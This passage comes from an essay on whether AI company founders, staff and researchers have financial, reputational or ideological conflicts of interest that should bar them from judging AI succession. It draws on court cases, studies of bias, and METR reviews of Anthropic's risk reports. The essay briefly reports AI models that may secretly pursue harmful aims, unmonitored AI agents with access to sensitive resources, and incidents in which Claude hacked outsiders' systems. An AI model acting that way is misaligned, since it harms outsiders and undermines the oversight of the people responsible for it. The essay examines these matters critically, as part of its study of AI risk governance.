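Sam Altman is a harder case for a rule about shareholdings, since he has said publicly that he owns no stake in OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that he had invested in start-ups that do business with the company, which is a less direct interest. Even without those investments, he would resemble the mayor in *Ward*, because he has to keep OpenAI funded. OpenAI's latest private valuation target is $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

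Ordinary staff have large holdings too. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff of about 5,300 had options and other equity worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offering price. Outside estimates cited in the article suggest that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, and that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million. These estimates come from a model rather than payroll records, so they may be some way off. Still, an engineer with a fixed salary and no shares, who would resemble the mayor in *Dugan*, must be rare at Anthropic.

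Some shareholders have already sold part of their stake. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing stockholders would sell 23.6 million shares in its public offering, worth nearly $2 billion. Selling weakens a shareholder's financial interest in what happens next, because they keep the cash even if the company fails, but most people sell only part of their stake.

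Voting power is a stake separate from wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic has issued a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide and no right to any profit. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share, though a separate trust elects a majority of the board. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a founder keeps a say in how that share votes as long as he or she retains 2 per cent of the ordinary stock held at the offering. For Amodei, that is about 4.8 million shares. He could give away the other 98 per cent and still help cast the controlling vote, with about $420 million at stake.

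Founders at other companies have similar power. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about three fifths of the votes at Meta. Musk has supervoting shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. If shareholders at any of these companies voted on a step towards succession, one or two founders could decide the result.

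### What the money rewards

A company's shares rise when investors expect it to earn more, and an AI company earns more by building more capable systems and persuading people to rely on them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the filing, describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic tells investors that rivals will beat it if it fails to do so. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. A company in that position needs customers to hand over more and more of their work, even if no one there wants AI to govern.

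The same reasoning gives shareholders no motive to have humanity replaced. A share is a person's claim under human law, and if people die out, nobody is left to collect. A founder who died with everyone else would lose his $21 billion. The one exception would be someone who expected to survive as a computer copy of himself and keep his property, and he would have to be quite optimistic that the technology would work and that courts would recognize the copy as the owner.

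The effect of handover on investors is less clear-cut. Shares might keep their value under an AI government that respected property rights, and their owners might become richer than ever, but an AI that allocated resources by need could make the same shares worthless. So investors have a financial reason to prefer handover to an AI that would uphold share ownership, a feature that may have little appeal to people who own no shares.

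The plainest effect of money is on how much risk a builder will accept. Suppose a company can release a system now or wait a year, and waiting would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by two percentage points. If each person, including the founder, values their own survival at 100 units, waiting is worth 2 units to each of them. Releasing now gives each person 1 unit of benefit from earlier cures and cheaper services, and gives the founder 4 more because his company beats its rivals. An ordinary person would therefore wait, while the founder, who gains 5 units in total, would release. He would choose a higher chance of being replaced even though he doesn't want that and values his life as much as anyone else does.

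The 4 units seem unrealistic for Amodei, who already has $21 billion and has promised to give most of it away. Another billion will hardly change his life, and he has a very pleasant life to lose. This suggests that money sways people who are not yet rich more than it sways founders. A new engineer whose stock has not vested may have more money at stake in the next release, relative to what she owns, than Amodei does. Companies also still need money, however rich their founders become, because they have to pay for computers.

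Stock options could make this worse. They often reward gambles, because the holder gains if the share price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls. The effect must be small for Anthropic's longer-serving staff, though. Cameron reports that employees' options have an average exercise price of $2.91, so at a market price near $88 the holder loses almost as much from a fall as an ordinary shareholder would. Options issued at today's price would still reward gambles.

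A court applying *Dimes* would not need this arithmetic, since a judge's shareholding in a party is enough to disqualify the judge. The arithmetic matters outside the courtroom, because the condition for extending the rule there was that the interests of the decider and of the people bound by the decision *may* be opposed. A shareholder's financial interest matches nearly everyone's on replacement itself, but it may differ on the pace of development, how much risk to run and how far to rely on AI. The financial argument is therefore a clearer reason to bar builders from the decisions that might lead to succession than from deciding whether replacement would be good.

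### Whether warnings about AI also serve the companies

Executives with billions of dollars in AI shares warn the public that AI could be catastrophic, which looks like evidence that money has not biased their judgement. Critics answer that the warnings are good for business. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, appeared in late September, when investors were waiting for both companies to sell shares. It cited experts, analysts and former government evaluators who said the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in war.

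An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for several years. An OpenAI spokesperson said that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The first reply is a decent answer to suspicion about the timing, and Amodei's concern is older than Anthropic. In 2016 he and Chris Olah, another later co-founder, helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on how learning systems could cause accidents. Neither reply addresses the complaint about influence, because a company can sincerely want regulation and also want to write the rules.

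A better answer is that a warning may benefit the person who gives it and still be true, and that people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 and called for a pause.

Anthropic's filing is a partial test of the charge that the company uses fear mainly to attract investors. If that were so, one would expect a document written for investors to emphasize the danger. Mowshowitz complains that the company instead mentions existential risk only briefly there, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. This counts against the crude version of the charge, but it fits rather well with a subtler one, that the company talks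 to governments about catastrophe and to shareholders about growth.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). At the share price of a week earlier, a rise of that size would add nearly $1.5 billion to the value of Amodei's holding. One morning's trading does not show whether investors were rewarding caution or responding to rumours, which had circulated all weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

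The episode does show that a builder can delay without losing money. Outsiders therefore can't assume that every act of restraint is a sacrifice or that every warning is an advertisement. A builder's financial interest makes even its honest statements hard for others to rely on.

### A life's work and a place in history

In 2023 a senator asked Altman at a hearing whether he made a lot of money. He replied that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. If that is true, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, a test based on money misses most of what is at stake for him.

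Medical institutions have thought about conflicts of interest for longer than AI companies have. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. A doctor's primary interest might be a patient's health. The institute listed money and the wish for advancement and recognition among the secondary interests, but it concentrated its rules on money because money is easier to measure.

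Scientists compete above all to be first to a discovery, and the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1957 how bitterly they fight over who was first, even when no money depends on it. Fame is shared less evenly than profit. A company that comes second in a large market can still make its owners very rich, but Elisha Gray, who filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell, is known mostly for having lost. Someone who wants to be remembered for building the first superintelligence has a strong reason to hurry, possibly stronger than the financial reason of owning shares.

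Curiosity can have much the same effect. In a 2015 profile in The New Yorker, Hinton said he expected political systems to misuse AI. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he worked on it, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." He was in his late sixties and had worked on neural networks for about four decades, and for much of that time they were out of fashion in his field. He would have needed unusual detachment to conclude that the world would be better off without them.

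But Hinton did change his mind in public. In 2023 he told The New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, told the BBC the same month that he felt "lost" over his. Neither man lost his standing, and Hinton received a Nobel Prize the following year. Concern for reputation doesn't always give people a reason to build AI. The executives who condemned handover in November 2026 have staked some of their reputation on human control, and would look foolish if they later recommended handover, even for good reasons.

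Unlike money, a reputation can be worth something to a person after death. If no humans were left, only machines could remember that person. Most people would find little value in that, but a builder who thought of the machines as his descendants might be satisfied to be remembered as their ancestor. Reputation can therefore give some people a stake in humanity being replaced, but only if they already hold certain beliefs about what would replace us.

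Courts object to a judge's interest in not having been wrong, which is narrower than ambition or self-promotion. No court disqualifies a judge for ambition, and self-promotion did not disqualify the auditor in *Porter*. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), Ronald Castille had, as a prosecutor, authorised his staff to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly thirty years later, as the state's chief justice, he refused to step aside when the case came before his court, and joined the decision to reinstate the sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should not have taken part, because someone in his position might be "psychologically wedded" to his earlier decision. Castille had no financial stake in the case and may well have been impartial.

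Suppose a company asks its chief scientist whether the system she has spent ten years building is fit to run a country. Saying yes would vindicate her career, and saying no would come close to admitting that it had failed. She is in Castille's position, and giving away her shares would not change that.

### Beliefs about who should inherit the future

The idea that machines should succeed us is at least as old as the modern AI industry. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, opened his book *Mind Children* with a future he welcomed, in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that we should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, asked in Scientific American in 1994 whether robots would inherit the earth, and answered,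 "Yes, but they will be our children."

Moravec's comparison of machines to children makes the replacement of humans sound like an ordinary part of family life, in which parents hope their children will outlive and surpass them. But parents do not usually die because they have a child, and Moravec had to assume that the machines would carry on something we care about, which is what a sceptic doubts. A couple also decides for itself whether to have a child, whereas Moravec's "we" includes billions of people who might not want machine successors.

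Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the most powerful person said to hold such a belief, though the evidence is second-hand. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that he heard Page and Musk argue at a party in Napa Valley. In his account, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Page called Musk a "speciesist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. Musk has told the story many times, including on television in 2023, to explain why he helped found OpenAI.

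Musk competes with Google and has a grievance, so his account alone would be weak evidence. Tegmark's is stronger because he was there and had less to gain. The accounts differ on details. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, while The New York Times places it in 2015. They agree on the word Page used and on the substance of the quarrel. Page does not seem to have published his own version, and he may have meant the remark to provoke Musk rather than to state a firm belief. He and Brin still hold voting control of Alphabet.

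Richard Sutton has been far more explicit. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for pioneering reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He is mainly an academic, at the University of Alberta, but he also helped run DeepMind's Edmonton office until 2023. In a talk that year called "AI Succession", he said that the passage from humanity to AI was inevitable and that we should "prepare for, but not fear" it. He set out his reasoning in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

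1. No single government or common view directs humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

From these four premises, Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. The first is plainly true at present, and progress since then has made the second and third look more likely. The fourth is doubtful as a general law, since the cleverest people do not run most countries. Even if all four hold, they support a forecast without showing that it is good news, and Sutton relies on a separate judgement when he says succession need not frighten us. Inevitability is also an awkward argument for builders to use, because their own work helps make succession inevitable, as it does the race between companies.

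Guillaume Verdon, a former Google physicist who founded the AI hardware company Extropic, helped to start a movement called effective accelerationism, which favours faster technological progress. He wrote under the name Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in 2023. In a statement of principles published in 2022, he and a collaborator declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They argued that physics favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should further this tendency, but they gave little reason why anybody should take moral guidance from thermodynamics. Having no allegiance to biology is weaker than wanting biology to end, but it does mean that their principle gives no grounds to object to machines replacing people if the machines used energy better.

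In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" for about a hundred guests in a San Francisco mansion. Wired reported that he proposed that the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly prefer it to determine the future of life. An unworthy machine would therefore have no claim to succeed us, a condition that neither Sutton nor Verdon insists on. Faggella also told Wired that his group, if anything, favored slowing AI down to head in the right direction. People can therefore want AI to replace humanity without wanting to rush its development, and shareholders can want to rush it even if they dread being replaced.

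Musk's remarks are easy to misread as support for successionism. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped we were not merely the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. In April 2025, when he owned an AI company, he wrote that it "increasingly appears" that humanity is one, without repeating the hope. But this was still a prediction, and he had argued against successionism in his quarrel with Page.

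### Whether a belief can disqualify anyone

Some institutions treat convictions as a possible conflict of interest. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, lists "intellectual beliefs", personal rivalries and academic competition as possible sources. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy disagreed in a 2016 article, "Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest". They argued that everyone has beliefs and experiences, that these often make a researcher better at the work, and that grouping them with payments makes the payments harder to control. Researchers can refuse or return a payment, but they can't give up a moral conviction in the same way.

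Courts mostly agree with Bero and Grundy about opinion. In 1972 William Rehnquist, then a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, declined to withdraw from *Laird v. Tatum*, a case about army surveillance of civilians, although he had earlier spoken publicly on the law involved. He wrote that a justice whose mind was blank on constitutional questions would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias". His refusal was controversial, partly because he had testified to Congress about that dispute. But his general point is hard to deny, since someone who has never formed a view on whether a machine could matter morally has probably never thought about it.

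Commitment to a cause involves having a role in it as well as an opinion, as Lord Hoffmann did in the *Pinochet* case. By analogy, Faggella could not be an impartial judge of a proposal from his own group, but an engineer who attended his symposium out of curiosity could.

Prejudgement is harder to identify, and American courts apply a stricter standard to officials deciding a particular case than to officials making general rules. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that Paul Rand Dixon, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, should have withdrawn from a case against a charm school. While the case was pending, he had given a speech criticising advertisements that promised charm-school students careers as air hostesses. The court reasoned that a disinterested observer might conclude that he had partly judged the case before hearing it. In 1979 the same court let a later chairman,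 Michael Pertschuk, take part in making rules on television advertising to children, although he had already spoken strongly against such advertising. The court held that to remove an official from making general rules, a challenger must clearly show that the official has an "unalterably closed mind".

The test for disqualification depends on whether a decision about succession is more like the charm school case or the advertising rules. A decision about everybody's future looks like general policy, and under the looser standard for policy very few believers would have to withdraw. Sutton would pass if he could name evidence that would persuade him that people should resist succession. But courts tolerate outspoken rule-makers partly because a legislature can reverse their decisions and a court can review them. Without those safeguards, there is a good case for the stricter test. Under that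 test, Sutton's lectures would probably disqualify him from judging a proposal for succession, and calling gradual handover a "terrible idea" might disqualify Altman. Page's reported remarks are too old and too indirect to support much of a case for disqualifying him.

One objection to going further and barring people for their moral views is that this would exclude everyone who has thought about the matter. Such a rule would also be hard to apply evenly. Excluding people who believe that machine minds could matter as much as human ones, while keeping those who believe they could not, would partly decide the question by choosing who may discuss it. The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968). Illinois had let prosecutors remove every potential juror who had scruples about the death penalty, and they removed nearly half of the people called. The Court overturned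 the death sentence, holding that the state could exclude people who would refuse to consider the penalty whatever the evidence, but not people who merely had moral objections to it.

The same line seems right for succession. A conviction should disqualify someone from judging only if they also have a role in promoting the cause, or if no evidence could change their verdict. This rule would admit many people whose opinions others would find appalling, including some who would be content to see humanity end. The remaining worry is that the group could be skewed even if each member is fit to judge. Each juror in *Witherspoon* was fit to serve, but the Court described the jury as "uncommonly willing to condemn a man to die", because the prosecutors had excluded people who might have disagreed.

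## How a stake changes judgement

The Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest comes largely from a 1993 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Thompson thought that most secondary interests, such as a doctor's income or her family's needs, were legitimate and that some were desirable. In his account, a conflict exists as soon as circumstances tend to give such an interest too much weight, even if nobody has acted badly. A surgeon who buys shares in a maker of hip implants has a conflict as soon as she buys them, even if she always chooses the best implant for each patient.

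Thompson judged the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the decision and how much harm would follow if it did. Wide discretion makes influence more likely, and the harm grows with the number of people affected and the difficulty of correcting a mistake. By these criteria, AI builders' stake in a decision about succession would be a severe conflict even if the chance of bias were small.

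His account is hard to apply to AI builders in one respect. A doctor's primary interest comes from her profession, but no profession has a duty to decide humanity's future, and a company's directors already have duties to the company. Anyone who claimed to decide for everybody would presumably have to put everybody's good first. A builder who made that claim would then have to treat loyalty to the company as a secondary interest, even though it is part of the job.

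### How honest people reach convenient conclusions

A stake can bias people who are trying to be fair, because it affects which evidence they notice. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments in which students played the two sides of a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same file and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, before trying to settle. Plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than defendants'. The gap was nearly $18,000 when they were asked what settlement would be fair, so the role shifted their views of fairness at least as much as their predictions.

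In a later version with nearly a hundred pairs, some students learned which side they were on before they read the file and others afterwards. In the first group 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent in the second. Both groups had the same incentives when they bargained, so the difference arose during the reading, when students who already had a side gave more weight to the facts that helped it.

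Negotiators with real money at stake behave similarly. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* recounts how Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague wrote to the presidents of all the school boards in Pennsylvania and the heads of the teachers' unions, asking each to list districts comparable to their own. Average salaries were about 2 per cent higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed. The difference was small, but strikes were more common where the two lists were further apart. Every district on a list might be a defensible comparison, and the bias would lie in which ones came to mind.

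People also demand more proof of unwelcome conclusions. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their saliva for a supposed enzyme deficiency, using a strip of ordinary paper that never changed colour. Students who believed that an unchanged strip meant they were ill waited longer for the colour to change, and repeated the test more often, than students who believed it meant they were healthy. Checking results is good practice, but people who check only the bad ones will end up with too favourable a picture. An AI company could make this mistake if its staff looked for errors in every test that gave an alarming result about a model but accepted reassuring results unchecked.

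Self-selection can make AI companies more optimistic even if having a stake changes nobody's mind, because people who think advanced AI will go well are more likely to join, and people who come to think otherwise are more likely to leave. In "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed how a similar process works among groups that can each act alone. If twenty teams honestly estimate the value of a risky step and each is free to take it, the team with the most optimistic estimate will go first. Such steps would therefore happen too often even if the average estimate were exactly right. Taking away the optimists' shares would not correct for self-selection, because they were optimistic before they owned any.

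### Auditors and hired agents

Auditors are supposed to serve the people who rely on a company's accounts, but they are "hired, paid, and even fired" by the organisations they check, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* observes. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from a large American firm five invented accounting problems without a clear answer. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others.

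The gap is modest, but the set-up gave it little chance to appear. No client was real, the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. A second measure, the auditors' own valuations, leaned the same way less clearly. (The published test statistic and significance level for it do not match, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

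In their next experiment, 112 volunteers played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a fictitious company, which a panel of experts had valued at $14 million. After giving public advice, each agent wrote an estimate that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to the experts' figure. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups greatly underestimated their bias. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million.

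How agents were paid did not significantly affect these private estimates. Agents on a fixed fee also leaned towards their own side, although they gained nothing by it. In a third experiment, which also used fixed fees, 57 per cent of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25 per cent were right.

These results suggest that a builder who gives away her shares but keeps working for the company may keep much of the bias. They are weak evidence that money is harmless, because only about nineteen agents were assigned to each form of payment and the sums were a few dollars. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have written biased private estimates merely to be consistent with their public ones, but reply that working professionals would feel this pressure even more. If so, executives who have spoken publicly for or against handover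 would find it hard to reconsider the question.

Outside the laboratory the process is usually slower. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this gradual process "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals often do not notice how compromised they have become. An auditor who would refuse a bribe may accept a slightly generous estimate this year, then judge next year's estimate against it.

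### Sponsored drug trials

Drug trials offer the largest body of evidence on how a stake changes judgement, because most published reports name their funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared trials paid for by manufacturers with other trials. Together these papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If half of independent trials favoured a drug, for example, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would.

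The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of method, so a reader looking only for sloppy work would have missed the difference. Part of the difference was in the write-up, where the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83).

Later and narrower studies give a more mixed picture. The same review's estimate of the ratio for positive outcomes was 1.32 in its 2012 edition and fell slightly as evidence accumulated. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that, in surgery, five studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those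 funded partly by industry.

These figures do not prove that money changed anyone's judgement, because companies may simply pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. But that cannot explain the results of trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, which Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed in 2006. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90 per cent of the sponsored trials, and trials of the same two drugs reached opposite results depending on which company paid. Both results can be honest if each company picks the doses and measures that suit its own product, but a doctor cannot rely on both when deciding which drug to prescribe.

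### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the usual answer to a conflict of interest, but Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of The New England Journal of Medicine, doubts that knowing about a stake lets people allow for it. He told The Carlat Report that a reader who learns of a financial conflict still does not know "how to interpret it". An author with a conflict may be slightly biased, badly biased or not biased at all.

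In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest helps the person being advised. Volunteers saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and guessed the value of the coins, using written advice from people who had examined the jar closely. Advisers who earned more if the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more if the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when the volunteers were going to be told about this incentive. Volunteers who were told discounted the advice, but by too little, so they guessed less accurately and earned less than those who were not told.

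To explain the higher suggestions, the researchers proposed that advisers who expect their advice to be discounted exaggerate to compensate, and that some feel a warning entitles them to exaggerate. In a 2002 article summarised by Management And Accounting Web, Loewenstein, Moore and Max Bazerman had already argued that disclosure could increase auditors' bias and that investors could not accurately correct for it.

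Cain, Loewenstein and Moore replicated the perverse effect in 2011, but other experimenters found that it weakened or disappeared when advisers had a reputation to protect or faced penalties for bad advice. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often avoided them when they could. Disclosure therefore seems to help most when advisers will deal with the same people again or can give up the interest. Builders making a one-off decision about succession would have no repeat dealings to protect, and they can't easily give up their careers.

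Disclosures also tend to leave out important details. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of cholesterol drugs, 95 of them with declared industry funding. Only 20 of those 95 reported what the sponsor had done.

### What the evidence from AI shows

Evidence about AI is much thinner. In "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. At four leading universities, more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. The paper showed how widespread the ties were, but not that they had changed anyone's conclusions.

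Researchers do not yet seem to have made the most useful comparison, between equally expert people with and without a stake in an AI company. Even that would be hard to interpret, because people choose whether to work at one. If employees turned out to be calmer about AI risk than outsiders, owning shares might have made them calmer, or more worried people might have chosen not to join. The best study would follow the same people before and after they join a company.

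The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence, some of it from METR's own tests, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a trivial error that seems to have helped the company's case.

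Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a more basic danger, that the company's models might secretly pursue harmful aims. The company argued that severe hidden misalignment of a general kind was very unlikely. It also had Claude review the assessment, which was an odd choice because the report is about whether Claude can be trusted.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in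 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

In each review, METR thought the company's conclusion was probably right but that the company had not shown it. This resembles the sponsored trials whose conclusions went further than their results, and it is what one would expect if people ask for less proof of welcome news. But three reviews of two reports from one company are not enough to establish the cause, with no report by a disinterested author for comparison. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control, so a disinterested author might have written an equally weak report.

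Some of Anthropic's conduct is also evidence against bias. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several embarrassing disclosures in the August document, including an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have left that out. Anthropic was less forthcoming in a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. It blamed a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled this better.

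METR's own independence is open to question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff would fail the legal test of independence for accountants, and quotes its admission that some of them have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. The experiments with hired agents are a reason to take this worry seriously. It casts more doubt on METR's agreement with Anthropic than on its criticisms, which friendship is unlikely to have produced.

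### From drug trials to succession

The experiments and trials are better evidence that people with a side tend to favour it, often without knowing how much, than of how large the bias is. Nobody can calculate from the ratio of 1.27 in drug trials how likely a builder is to misjudge succession. The ratio may not even apply across medicine, since less is known about industry funding of basic research, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

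AI builders might be less biased than drug companies, because a catastrophe could kill a founder, while a manufacturer can survive selling a useless drug. Fear for one's life is a stronger motive for accuracy than a three-dollar bonus. But fear motivates accuracy best when the danger is near and obvious, and builders disagree about whether the danger from AI is either.

In other ways the conditions are worse. The auditors leaned towards their clients on problems to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and there is no agreed answer to whether machines should govern people. The students in the lawsuit disagreed about fairness even more than about the facts, so there is little reason to think moral judgement escapes the effect. If one sponsored trial misleads doctors, somebody else can run another, and researchers found the bias in drug research by comparing thousands of trials,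 but humanity would decide on permanent succession only once.

### Whether pointing to motives is a fallacy

Anyone who answers a builder's argument by mentioning his shares seems to commit the circumstantial *ad hominem*, the fallacy of rejecting a claim because of the position of the person who makes it. C. S. Lewis called a similar habit "Bulverism" and complained that it explains why a man is wrong without first showing that he is. This kind of suspicion can also be applied to anything a builder does. Amodei, defending a list of costly things Anthropic had done for safety, remarked that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. He was right, and we can't learn why a builder did something from a theory of motives that would fit whatever he did.

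A builder's stake in AI is no reason to reject an argument that others can check. If he publishes a proof that a system cannot copy itself, what he owns has no bearing on whether the proof is sound. The same goes for Forethought's moral case for handover.

Testimony is different, because the listener must rely on the speaker. Suppose half of all AI systems are safe, and an impartial expert approves 90 per cent of the safe ones and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones. Her approval raises the chance that a system is safe from 50 to 82 per cent. An interested expert who approves 98 per cent of the safe ones and 60 per cent of the dangerous ones raises it only to 62 per cent. But his rejection lowers the chance to 5 per cent, while hers lowers it to 11 per cent. Taking his stake into account therefore means trusting him less when he reassures people and more when he warns them, without assuming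 that he is lying or that the system is dangerous.

The reply so far concerns how much weight to give a builder's word. The argument from stake must also address authority, because a judgement can deserve weight without being binding. The House of Lords set aside Lord Cottenham's ruling in *Dimes* even though it was correct. A builder's verdict on succession could likewise be true, and even well supported, without obliging other people to treat it as final.

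For years, the New England Journal of Medicine similarly refused to publish editorials by authors with a financial interest in the subject, because an editorial depends on the writer's selection and interpretation of evidence. The editors didn't have to claim that an excluded author was wrong. The same people could still publish their research if they declared the interest, since readers could examine the data. On some subjects, such as dermatology, the journal could hardly find an eligible author, according to The Independent's *Subtle hand of interest*, and in 2002 it relaxed the rule to cover only significant interests.

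A builder's evidence about AI is currently closer to an editorial than to published data, because the public can't check much of it. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it before publication, but did neither. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. That may be a good reason, both commercially and for safety, but the public still has to rely on the judgement of people who have seen the evidence, and the company has a stake in what they conclude.

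## How the values of AI builders and researchers differ from the public's

A builder with no money, reputation or cause at stake could still want a very different future from most people. The argument from unrepresentativeness claims that AI builders as a group do, at least on matters relevant to succession. Pollsters have often surveyed the public about AI but have seldom surveyed the people who build it, and much of the evidence cited about builders' values comes from surveys of other groups.

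Four groups are easy to confuse. Technology founders start companies of every kind, most of which do not develop advanced AI. Academic AI researchers publish papers, mostly from universities, and few have any say in what the leading AI companies release. The argument is about the founders, executives and staff of those leading companies. The public is everyone the decision would bind, although most polls cover only American adults.

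### Technology founders

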